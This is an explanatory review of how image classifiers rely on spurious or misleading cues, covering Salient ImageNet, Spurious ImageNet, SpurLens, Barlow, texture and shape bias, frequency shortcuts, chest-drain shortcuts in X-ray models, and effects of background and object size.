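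A finger is clearly not part of a band aid. Whether a classifier should ignore the finger is less clear, and workers were not asked about it. A small beige strip is more likely to be a band aid if it is wrapped around a finger than if it is lying on a desk.

Workers judged all five cues spurious for each of the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The network's five most important units for "space bar" therefore all seemed to respond to something other than the space bar. Workers also judged one of these units spurious for "desk", so it may respond to something like computer equipment. Classifiers may be especially likely to rely on spurious cues when the object is small. In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected masks for 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, and found that the objects took up less of the picture and were less often in the centre than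 those in a comparison dataset.

In some classes, such as "lakeside", the scene is itself the object. Workers still judged one of the cues for "lakeside", unit 516, to be spurious. Singla and Feizi show the unit's pattern in pictures but do not name it. Workers also judged the unit spurious for "dock", so it probably responds to something docks and lakesides share, such as water or sky. If it is water, the verdict is odd, since Wang and colleagues give water at a lakeshore as an example of a cue that is not spurious. If it is sky, someone still has to decide whether the sky is part of a lakeside, which an outline cannot settle.

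Workers did accept surroundings as core for some other scenes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a unit that probably responds to mountains. Workers judged it spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for mountains, volcanoes and valleys. A valley is the low ground between mountains, so in that case workers accepted something around the object as part of it. The only apparent reason to treat the keys around a space bar differently is that people think of a space bar as a thing and a valley as a place.

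### Covering all of ImageNet

Singla and colleagues asked workers the same question about the remaining 768 classes. Workers judged 468 of the 3,840 new cues spurious, or 12%. The two studies together found 630 spurious cues among 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five cues were spurious. Researchers have used these marks to train new models and to test models by adding noise to the marked regions.

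The new check on the heatmaps was harder because it covered the 260 images per class that activated a unit most, rather than 65, and workers compared 15 of them. They confirmed 96.5% of the core cues but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, leaving 83 spurious cues unconfirmed. The overall rate, 95.3%, is close to the core rate because seven in eight cues are core. Spurious cues were probably confirmed less often because scenery varies more from picture to picture than parts of an animal do.

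The crowd workers said only where a pattern was, and the voting rule then determined from their answers whether the pattern counted as spurious. Wang and colleagues, who also report these annotations, see the human annotator as a strength because a person gets to decide which cues a model should be insensitive to, but the crowd workers did not make that decision.

Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing the workers with a program that would outline the object and flag a unit as spurious if most of its heatmap fell outside the outline. This would be faster, but it would change the label in some boundary cases. Graffiti on a freight car, for example, would become core because it is inside the car's outline.

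### Two labellers and stricter criteria

Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only cues that can trigger a class prediction by themselves, so they required more evidence. They used components rather than single units. A component is a weighted combination of units that captures how a class's training images differ from one another. For each component, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to make the component as strong as possible. If the result shows a bird feeder but no hummingbird, the component probably detects feeders.

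For each class, they kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A machine-learning researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated image mainly showed an object that does not belong to the class.
- The five training images with the strongest response all showed that object.
- The heatmaps fell mainly outside the class object.

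The researcher took about 45 seconds per class, or less than five seconds per component, and finished all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, identifying 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

The two labellers agreed on about 96% of the marked components. This figure doesn't measure how many spurious cues the first labeller missed, because the second did not recheck the roughly 9,700 components that the first had left unmarked.

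The choice of what to show the labellers also mattered. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from 100 of their classes, and Salient ImageNet lists no spurious cue for 46 of these. One is "freight car", for which Neuhaus and colleagues found graffiti as a spurious cue. Salient ImageNet's workers were instructed that graffiti is not part of a freight car, but they could apply this only to the five units they saw. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top five units for a class often respond to very similar images. For "hummingbird", for example, none of the five picks out the feeder. The components that Neuhaus and colleagues used instead are designed to overlap less.

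The two procedures are hard to compare overall, since they used different networks and one showed five candidates per class while the other showed ten. Salient ImageNet found more spurious cues in total, partly because its criteria were looser.

### A language model as annotator

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They wanted to test models that answer questions about pictures, and they started from the name of a class instead of the units of a network. For each class, they had GPT-4 suggest 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of the class without being part of it.

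GPT-4 then filtered the suggestions by answering yes-or-no questions. It kept a suggestion only if it could exist without the class object, was not part of the object, and was not something that nearly all objects of the class have. An object detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly each remaining cue appeared in them. For each class, Hosseini and colleagues selected the cue that made the largest difference to the tested model's answers.

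The filter for object parts also has unclear boundaries. Its prompt counts something as a part if it is often physically attached to the object, but also includes advice to answer "yes" only if the object generally cannot exist without it. A dog's collar and a wine bottle's label both pass the first test and fail the second. As in the crowd study, examples settle cases that the wording leaves unclear. The prompt's examples count the label as part of the bottle but do not count the collar as part of the dog.

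Another filter removes anything inseparable from the object, with a train and its railroad as an example. Tracks can therefore never be identified as a spurious cue for "train", although they are not part of one. The same filters would probably remove the keyboard as a cue for "space bar", a class for which crowd workers judged all five cues spurious. Every suggestion also has to be a physical object, so GPT-4 could not propose a brown coat for "cow" even without the filter for parts.

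Hosseini and colleagues report several kinds of agreement, including how often GPT-4's suggestions matched those of two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. For the classes in Hard ImageNet, about half of each model's suggestions were nearly equivalent to one of GPT-4's. For the classes in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the share was 42–43%. This comparison left out the more detailed filters, including the one with the collar and the wine label.

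People also checked the object detector's judgments of whether a cue was present, and agreed with 93% of them for COCO and about 90% for ImageNet. Neither result shows whether GPT-4 separates an object from its surroundings the way people would. Newer models may well do better at this, but they would still only be judging a cue's location.

### What the three answers cannot record

Salient ImageNet's rule turns three possible answers about a cue's location into two labels, core and spurious. These labels can't record that a cue on the object is misleading or that one in the background is informative, even when the researchers notice such a cue. For example, Singla and colleagues point out that a flame can be so bright that it hides the matchstick. The flame is labeled spurious, even though in such a picture it is good evidence that a matchstick is there.

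The opposite case comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which a classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Wang and colleagues list brightly coloured feathers as a core cue for "landbird". The feathers are part of the bird, but male mallards are waterbirds with bright green heads, and many sparrows are dull brown.

The table shows six cues coded first under the three-way rule and then under the two separate questions. It is only an illustration. Nobody collected votes on the last column, and its answers depend on the conditions given there.

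| Cue | Three-way answer | Label | Where the cue is | Should the classifier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers, for "cat" | Main object | Core | In the object | Yes, together with other parts |
| Bright feathers, for "landbird" | Main object | Core | In the object | No, if some waterbirds are bright too |
| Graffiti, for "freight car" | Separate object | Spurious | Co-occurring object | No, because walls have graffiti too |
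| Flame, for "matchstick" | Separate object | Spurious | Co-occurring object | Yes, if glare hides the match |
| Water, for a coot in full view | Background | Spurious | Background | No, because the bird is enough |
| Water, for a coot too distant to show its markings | Background | Spurious | Background | Yes, if the other classes are birds that avoid water |

The label matches the last column for the whiskers, the graffiti and the coot in full view, and conflicts with it for the other three. This split is not an error rate, because it depends on which cues were chosen. The two coot rows are the biggest problem for the rule, because they have the same cue in the same location and differ only in how visible the bird is. A single label for each pair of class and cue therefore can't be right for every photograph.

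The rule's best defence is that crowd workers can apply it consistently. They know what a coot is and can see whether a red patch is on the bird or on the water. They could only guess whether a developer's classifier should rely on the water, because they do not know which photographs it will have to handle. As the dog's limbs show, the answers quickly become strange when the question is about more than location. The rule is also cheap to apply. At ten cents an answer, five answers for each of the 1,160 cues cost about $580.

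This is a good argument for asking workers about location and keeping their answers, which stay valid when the task changes. It gives much less support for relabelling "background" as "spurious" before anyone has said what the classifier is for. A developer could instead use the three answers to record where each cue is, then add a second answer on whether the classifier should rely on that cue for the task at hand. At the pace of Neuhaus and colleagues' first labeller, going through all 5,000 cues would take a little over six hours, though this second judgement probably takes longer than seeing where a cue is.

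## Misleading cues inside the object

Salient ImageNet labels every cue on the object "core", but relying on such a cue can still mislead a classifier in at least four ways. The classifier can depend too heavily on one real part, such as the buckle of a purse. It can rely on a surface property such as texture or colour. It can use another attribute that correlates with the label, as when it judges hair colour partly by gender. Or it can respond to a mark or device lying over the region it should judge, such as a chest drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung. Each can make the classifier miss real cases and raise false alarms.

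| Cue the classifier relies on | A case it may miss | A case it may label wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Buckle, for "purse" | A purse without a buckle | A buckled belt |
| Grey wrinkled skin, for "elephant" | A smooth bronze elephant | A wrinkled grey blanket |
| Being a woman, for "blond hair" | A blond man | A woman with light brown hair |
| Chest drain, for "collapsed lung" | An untreated collapsed lung | A healed lung with the drain still in |

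A drain is strictly a separate object, like a dog's collar. It belongs in this group because it lies within the outline of the chest, so any mask of the chest includes it.

### How Barlow groups a classifier's errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a method for finding what a classifier's errors have in common. It works on one class at a time. For example, a developer gathers all the images labelled "purse" to study missed purses, or all the images the classifier called "purse" to study false alarms.

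Barlow then measures how strongly each image shows various cues. Its cue detectors are units in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, the kind Singla and Feizi later used for Salient ImageNet. The classifier under study can be a different network. Barlow keeps the 20 cues that give the most information about whether the classifier was right and uses them to build a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this cue weaker than 0.36?" For each question, the training algorithm picks the cue and threshold that best separate errors from correct answers. A tree has at most three levels of questions so that people can read it.

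Two numbers describe each group of images that the tree produces:

error rate = errors in the group / images in the group

error coverage = errors in the group / errors in the whole class

A useful group has both a high error rate and high coverage, meaning that it contains a large share of the class's errors. Five odd photographs that the classifier always gets wrong have an error rate of 100% but cover few of the errors, while the whole class covers every error but doesn't help explain them. Singla and colleagues looked for groups with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the whole class's and coverage above 20%. With one question per tree, they found such a group for 59.6% of ImageNet's classes when they grouped images by label, and for 21.1% when they grouped them by prediction.

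### The purse without a buckle

The purse example comes from a standard ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015. It misclassified 30.85% of the ImageNet training images labelled "purse". Singla and colleagues used training images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. The tree split the class by the strength of a cue that appears to be a buckle. Images where this cue was weak had an error rate of 41.79% and accounted for 64.09% of all the errors.

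The error rate of the remaining images follows from these figures. Let p be the share of purse images in which the buckle cue is weak. The errors in that group, as a share of all purse images, can be written in two ways:

p × 41.79% = 64.09% × 30.85%

So p is about 47%. The other 53% of the images hold the remaining 35.91% of the errors, and their error rate is

(35.91% × 30.85%) / 52.7% ≈ 21%

In a class of 1,300 images, that means the classifier missed roughly 257 of the 615 purses with a weak buckle cue and roughly 144 of the other 685. It was about twice as likely to miss a purse when the cue was weak.

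The coverage of 64% overstates the buckle's importance, because a group with nearly half the images would hold nearly half the errors anyway. If the weak-buckle purses had the same 21% error rate as the others, about 128 of the 401 errors would disappear, or just under a third. Singla and colleagues' score for a tree, which averages the groups' error rates weighted by their coverage, is also modest at 34.33%, only 3.5 points above the error rate for the whole class.

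Even the figure of one third assumes that the missing buckle caused the errors. Purses without buckles may differ in other ways, such as by being softer or less boxy. Barlow's detectors also belong to a separate network, so the tree shows that the classifier's errors correlate with a weak buckle cue, but not that the classifier itself uses buckles. Singla and colleagues call the analysis correlational and leave causal tests to later work.

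The tree also doesn't show what kind of cue it has found. Singla and colleagues call a cue a spurious correlation if it is causally unrelated to the class but tends to occur with it, like food on a plate. They call it an overemphasised feature if it is causally related to the class but the classifier relies on it so heavily that it fails when the cue is absent. Someone has to look at the pictures and decide which description fits. In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, each of whom inspected two classes, all could describe the cues for at least one class and ten could do so for both. One practitioner thought a hair detector should play no part in recognising seat belts. Another said a model that focused on a dog's face should also look at the legs and coat.

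### Is an overemphasised part spurious?

Singla and colleagues use the buckle in their introduction as an example of a feature that is causally related to the class, but in their results section they call it "correlated, not causal".

The buckle can reasonably be called a spurious cue for purses. *Spuriosity Rankings* requires a core cue to be essential to the class, but a purse without a buckle is still a purse, and belts and sandals have buckles too. The share of purses with buckles also changes with fashion, which makes the cue unstable in Arjovsky and colleagues' sense.

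A counterargument is that the buckle is real evidence and the classifier merely gives it too much weight. Suppose 60% of purses have a visible buckle, compared with 10% of the other objects a classifier has to sort. Seeing a buckle should multiply the odds of "purse" by 60/10, or 6. Not seeing one should multiply them by 40/90, or about 0.44. A clearly visible strap and clasp could easily outweigh that small penalty, so a classifier that rejects purses for lack of a buckle gives the buckle far too much weight.

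The second answer is more useful to a developer because it indicates how much weight the cue should get. A cue that provides no evidence under the conditions of use should get zero weight. The buckle should get some weight, but less than the classifier gives it. If a developer trained the classifier to ignore buckles, it would lose evidence in photographs where a coat hides everything else.

However, this calculation doesn't require the buckle to be part of the purse. A collar would also be evidence for "dog" if dogs wore collars more often than the other animals in the task. A cue that is part of the object is more likely to stay linked to the label in new places, since a purse keeps its buckle wherever someone photographs it, but being part of the object doesn't determine how much weight the cue should get.

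### Texture and shape

Texture is the fine, repeating pattern of a surface, such as fur or elephant skin. Many researchers came to see it as the typical misleading cue on the object after *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images in which texture and shape conflict. Geirhos and colleagues made these images with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, the top answer from ResNet-50, a CNN, was "Indian elephant".

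There were 1,280 such images, from 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other networks, the figure was between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training images seem to be at least partly responsible. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result chose the label matching the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that only combines evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70% of the images in ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% in the repainted version. Training on ImageNet's photographs therefore does little to make a network learn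 overall shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to the conflict test:

- The "texture" half of an image often includes colours and pieces of outline.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more of the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

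A network can prefer a cue without relying on it. For example, it may follow texture when texture conflicts with another cue, yet not need texture to classify an ordinary photograph.

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on cues by weakening one at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They tested a range of networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories, showing the people each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the outlines of parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

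| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT, a transformer network | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

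The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, but only a fifth of it when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The typical weakness of older networks would then be closer to the purse problem, because a buckle is also a local shape.

The columns are not quite comparable, though. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference between the two losses may therefore reflect how much of each cue the two methods removed. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that the basic ResNet-50 still relies on texture more than people do. When texture was reduced,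 the network lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. People often can't identify the textures in the conflict images, and their answers about texture scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new set of 6,000 images that show shape and texture separately, and agreement about texture rose to 0.80. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one.

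That 0.49 can't be generalised to ImageNet as a whole, because it partly reflects which classes Kim and colleagues chose. They used ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The older finding that standard networks favour texture also still appears. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports it on a small set of conflict images, and reports that training with guidance from language shifts the networks towards shape. The objections to conflict images apply to these results too.

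Models that combine vision and language fall between older networks and people in how often they classify by shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original conflict images to a range of these models. When asked to pick a category, most chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Rewording the question moved one model's figure from 49% to 72% with little effect on its accuracy, so the preference is not a fixed property of how the model sees. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models recognised both shapes and textures less well than people did, and recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies.

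Whether texture or colour misleads a classifier also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained networks of the same type on several kinds of images and found that those trained on satellite images relied most on texture, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Both can be sensible, since a ploughed field seen from above is largely a texture, and the colour of stained tissue can be part of the diagnosis.

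### Frequency shortcuts

A network can depend on texture for a few classes even if it has no general preference for it. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for such classes by breaking images down into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Wang and colleagues define a frequency shortcut as a small subset of frequencies from which a network can recognise a class. Most of the shortcuts they found correspond to textures.

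Trying every subset of frequencies would take far too long, so the researchers searched in six stages. At each stage, the program repeatedly sampled 60% of the remaining frequencies and kept the samples from which the network classified best. After six stages, 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the original frequencies remained. Searching all of ImageNet this way took about nine days of computing, compared with an estimated 354 days for an earlier method.

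The strongest case was "window screen", the fine mesh that keeps insects out. A small ResNet recognised 66% of the ordinary test pictures of window screens, but 94% when the filter kept only the chosen frequencies. The rest of the picture, such as the garden behind the mesh, had apparently interfered with recognition. These figures cover only pictures of window screens, so they don't measure how often the filter would make something else look like one. It is also hard to call this cue misleading, because a fine regular mesh is most of what a window screen looks like.

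Classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on those with added noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and toys, and about equally well on sketches. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to whether the texture survives, since a photograph taken in fog keeps much of an animal's fur pattern and a cartoon usually doesn't. The network with the most shortcut classes, a transformer called CCT, matched a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but was more accurate on the degraded ones (57.7% against 48.9%). It seems to have learned other cues in addition to the shortcuts.

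### Attributes that correlate with the label

A classifier for hair colour can learn to use gender if blond men are rare in its training photographs. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 blond people, of whom 950 are women, and 1,000 dark-haired people, of whom 500 are women. A classifier that labelled only the blond women as blond would misclassify all 50 blond men but still have an accuracy of 97.5%.

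This differs from the purse because gender adds no information about hair colour when the hair is clearly visible, whereas a buckle still helps identify a purse when the rest of it is hidden. Gender would help only if the hair were hard to see, for example under a hat, and only among people whose hair colour varies with gender as it does in the training set.

The location of such a cue is also unclear. Gender is an attribute of the object if the labelled object is the person, but if it is the hair, the cue lies mostly in the face and clothes around it. Signs of gender are spread over the whole person, so there is no single region to mask. Singla and Feizi said their heatmaps might miss this kind of cue.

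Comparing a classifier's accuracy between groups can neither prove nor rule out that it uses such a cue. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found no notable difference between female and male patients in how well a model detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. But the condition appeared in 3.7% of the training X-rays from female patients and 2.7% of those from male patients, a correlation so weak that the model had little to gain from using sex as a cue. The result is therefore weak evidence about the hair example, where 66% of the women are blond and only 9% of the men.

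### Marks and devices over the object

Chest drains are the best-documented case of a misleading device. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting one of these tubes to let out air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. An X-ray that shows a drain therefore usually comes from a patient whose doctors have already diagnosed the problem.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then measured an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher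 score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The overall AUC was a respectable 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The weaker result, for lungs without a drain, matters more to patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall score would get much less help than that score suggests with untreated patients, who need it most.

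More recent networks make the same error when the misleading cue is correlated with the label in their training data. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built a training set in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. They then tested networks on X-rays where the drain was a correct cue and on X-rays where it was misleading.

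| Network | AUC when the drain agrees with the diagnosis | AUC when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained in full on these X-rays | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| MedSigLIP, pretrained on medical images | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, pretrained on medical images | 0.90 | 0.64 |

An AUC of 0.23 is far worse than guessing, and it means the network usually gave a healthy patient with a drain a higher score than a sick patient without one. A correlation of 75% can be strong enough to cause this. In the training set, a drain is three times as common among the sick as among the others (75% against 25%), so its presence multiplies the odds of disease by 3 and its absence divides them by 3. If the drain is unrelated to how the lung looks among patients with the same diagnosis, a network that learned these odds correctly would need nine times as much evidence from the lung to give a patient without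 a drain the same score as a patient with one. When the signs in the lung are subtle, the drain therefore determines which patient scores higher.

The network had still learned something about lungs. When Kina and Petersen adjusted the DenseNet's scores separately for patients with and without drains, its AUC was 0.73 on both test sets. The sets had only 100 images in total, and the drain labels came from another network, so the exact figures are uncertain.

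In MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This is weak evidence that the model ignores drains. The researchers appear to have compared sick with healthy patients within each group, and a drain can't help the model rank patients who all have one. Their drain labels were also unreliable. When they looked at five X-rays of patients without the condition, three of those labelled "no drain" did contain a drain.

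Whether the drain is a spurious cue depends on the task. A researcher searching an archive for past cases of collapsed lung could reasonably use it. In an emergency department, where the aim is to find untreated cases, it is misleading because patients with a drain have already been treated.

### Why these cues survive a change of background

All of these cues stay with the object when its background changes. If a developer cuts purses out of their photographs and pastes them onto beaches and streets, the buckles remain, and they are as strongly correlated with the label "purse" as before. Testing on the new pictures will not reveal that a classifier relies on buckles, and training on them will not remove that reliance. Training may even increase it, since a classifier that can no longer use the background may depend more on cues within the object.

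Changes to the object itself, such as occlusion, can cause errors. If a hand covers a purse's buckle, a classifier that relies on the buckle may fail even though most of the purse is still visible. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when local shapes were broken up, so hiding a part it relies on could considerably reduce such a network's accuracy.

New subtypes cause errors in the same way. Purses without buckles, hornless cows and untreated patients are ordinary members of their classes that lack the cue. An average test score can hide a classifier's failures on them, as it did with the undrained lungs. Developers can check performance on a subtype only if they know it exists.

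Altered surfaces are the third source of errors. Paint, dirt, unusual lighting or an artist's style can remove a texture or colour and leave the shape intact, which is why classifiers did badly on cartoons and toys from classes with frequency shortcuts. Fog and camera noise leave enough of the surface pattern for the shortcut to work, so a classifier that does well on degraded photographs may still fail to recognise a painted elephant.

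## Misleading cues in the surroundings

Cues in the surroundings can cause false positives, when the cue appears without the object, and false negatives, when the object appears without the cue. Hosseini and colleagues measured both for fire hydrants, which usually stand on streets. They tested Llama-3.2, a Meta model that answers questions about pictures. It recognised 96% of the hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, false positives were about seven times as common in street scenes as in other scenes.

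A developer needs photographs of hydrants away from streets to find the false negatives, and photographs of streets without hydrants to find the false positives. Ordinary test sets contain few hydrants away from streets. They may contain no streets without hydrants, because someone collecting pictures for a "fire hydrant" class has no reason to include them.

Co-occurring objects and backgrounds also mislead classifiers in different circumstances. Backgrounds differ between sites, so every picture from a camera at a new site contains new background cues. A collar moves with the dog, so collars may be as common at the new site as in the training photographs. But a separate object, such as a bird feeder, can also appear without the labelled one.

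### Noise on one region at a time

To test how much classifiers depend on the surroundings, Singla and Feizi added random noise to one region of a picture and measured how far accuracy fell. They took the regions from Salient ImageNet's heatmaps, which crowd workers had sorted into core and spurious. The altered picture is

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the original picture, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and z is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the overall strength of the noise. At the usual setting of σ = 0.25, a pixel with a mask value of 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel with a mask value of 0.2 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a pixel with a mask value of 0 is unchanged.

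Singla and Feizi added noise to the region instead of blacking it out because the networks had not been trained on pictures with black patches. If blacking out the region lowered accuracy, it would be unclear whether the cause was the missing cue or the unfamiliar patch. Noise of this strength leaves the content visible, so a person would still give the same answer.

One of the clearest cases was the class "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the clean pictures. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any one core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

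Water usually fills more of a picture than a duck's head does and so receives more noise, which could explain part of the difference. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar total amounts of noise and found similar trends. The figures for core regions may also be low because a network that can't use the head can still use the wings and tail, so they don't show that the duck as a whole is unimportant to the network.

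In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious cue, noise on some spurious cue lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core cue. This criterion is lenient because a class can meet it if one core cue hardly matters, even when another core cue matters most. The averages are stronger evidence. For four standard networks, noise on all the marked core regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on all the marked spurious regions, at every noise strength. The networks seem not to distinguish between core and spurious regions, and ordinary training does not require them to.

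### Photographs that show only the cue

Every picture in the noise test contains the labelled object, so the test can show that a classifier misses drakes when the water changes, but not that it would label empty water "drake". Neuhaus and colleagues object that it is still unclear whether any of these cues are harmful, meaning that the cue alone can trigger the class.

They looked instead for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. For each cue they examined closely, they ranked nine million photographs from the public collection OpenImages by how strongly the cue appeared. From the top 625 that their own network assigned to the class, they kept only those that three other networks labelled the same way and that showed no visible object of the class. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car". Many of the 77 showed red flowers. OpenImages has few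 pictures of hummingbird feeders, so they added some from Flickr. All four networks labelled empty feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala".

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include no correct label for an empty feeder, so any label a classifier gives is wrong, and "hummingbird" is arguably the least bad. Giving the same label to bees on a feeder is an avoidable error, since "bee" is one of the classes.

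Neuhaus and colleagues then built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to mislabel it. Networks are rated by AUC, which for hummingbirds is the probability that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a random photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignores the cue should have an AUC close to 1. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the 100 classes, for some of the networks they tested, all from the early 2020s. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

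| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Two billion captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

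Training on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, helped considerably. For ConvNeXt-L, it cut the chance that a photograph of the cue alone outscores one of the actual object from about 20% to 9%. This is probably because feeders, flags and eucalyptus are also classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on it has to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Training on two billion web images did no better than training on ImageNet-21k. Some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", remained strongly affected even after training on ImageNet-21k.

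These scores don't show how often a network would mislabel photographs of feeders in people's gardens, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs that at least two networks had already mislabeled. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was one of the four networks used in the selection, which may have lowered its score.

### Small and off-centre objects

How much a background misleads a classifier also depends on how clearly the picture shows the object. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this in *Corner Cases* with a synthetic dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut the labelled object out of an ImageNet photograph along its bounding box and used a program to fill the hole with plausible scenery. They then shrank the object to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of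 ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks overall. It recognised 85.9% of the unaltered photographs.

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 (about 1/7) | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

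When the object was in the centre, changing the background lowered accuracy by 12 points if the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 39 points if it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner usually had less effect than shrinking it. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, the object's bounding box covers about half the picture on average and is usually near the middle, so the standard test rarely includes the hardest of these conditions.

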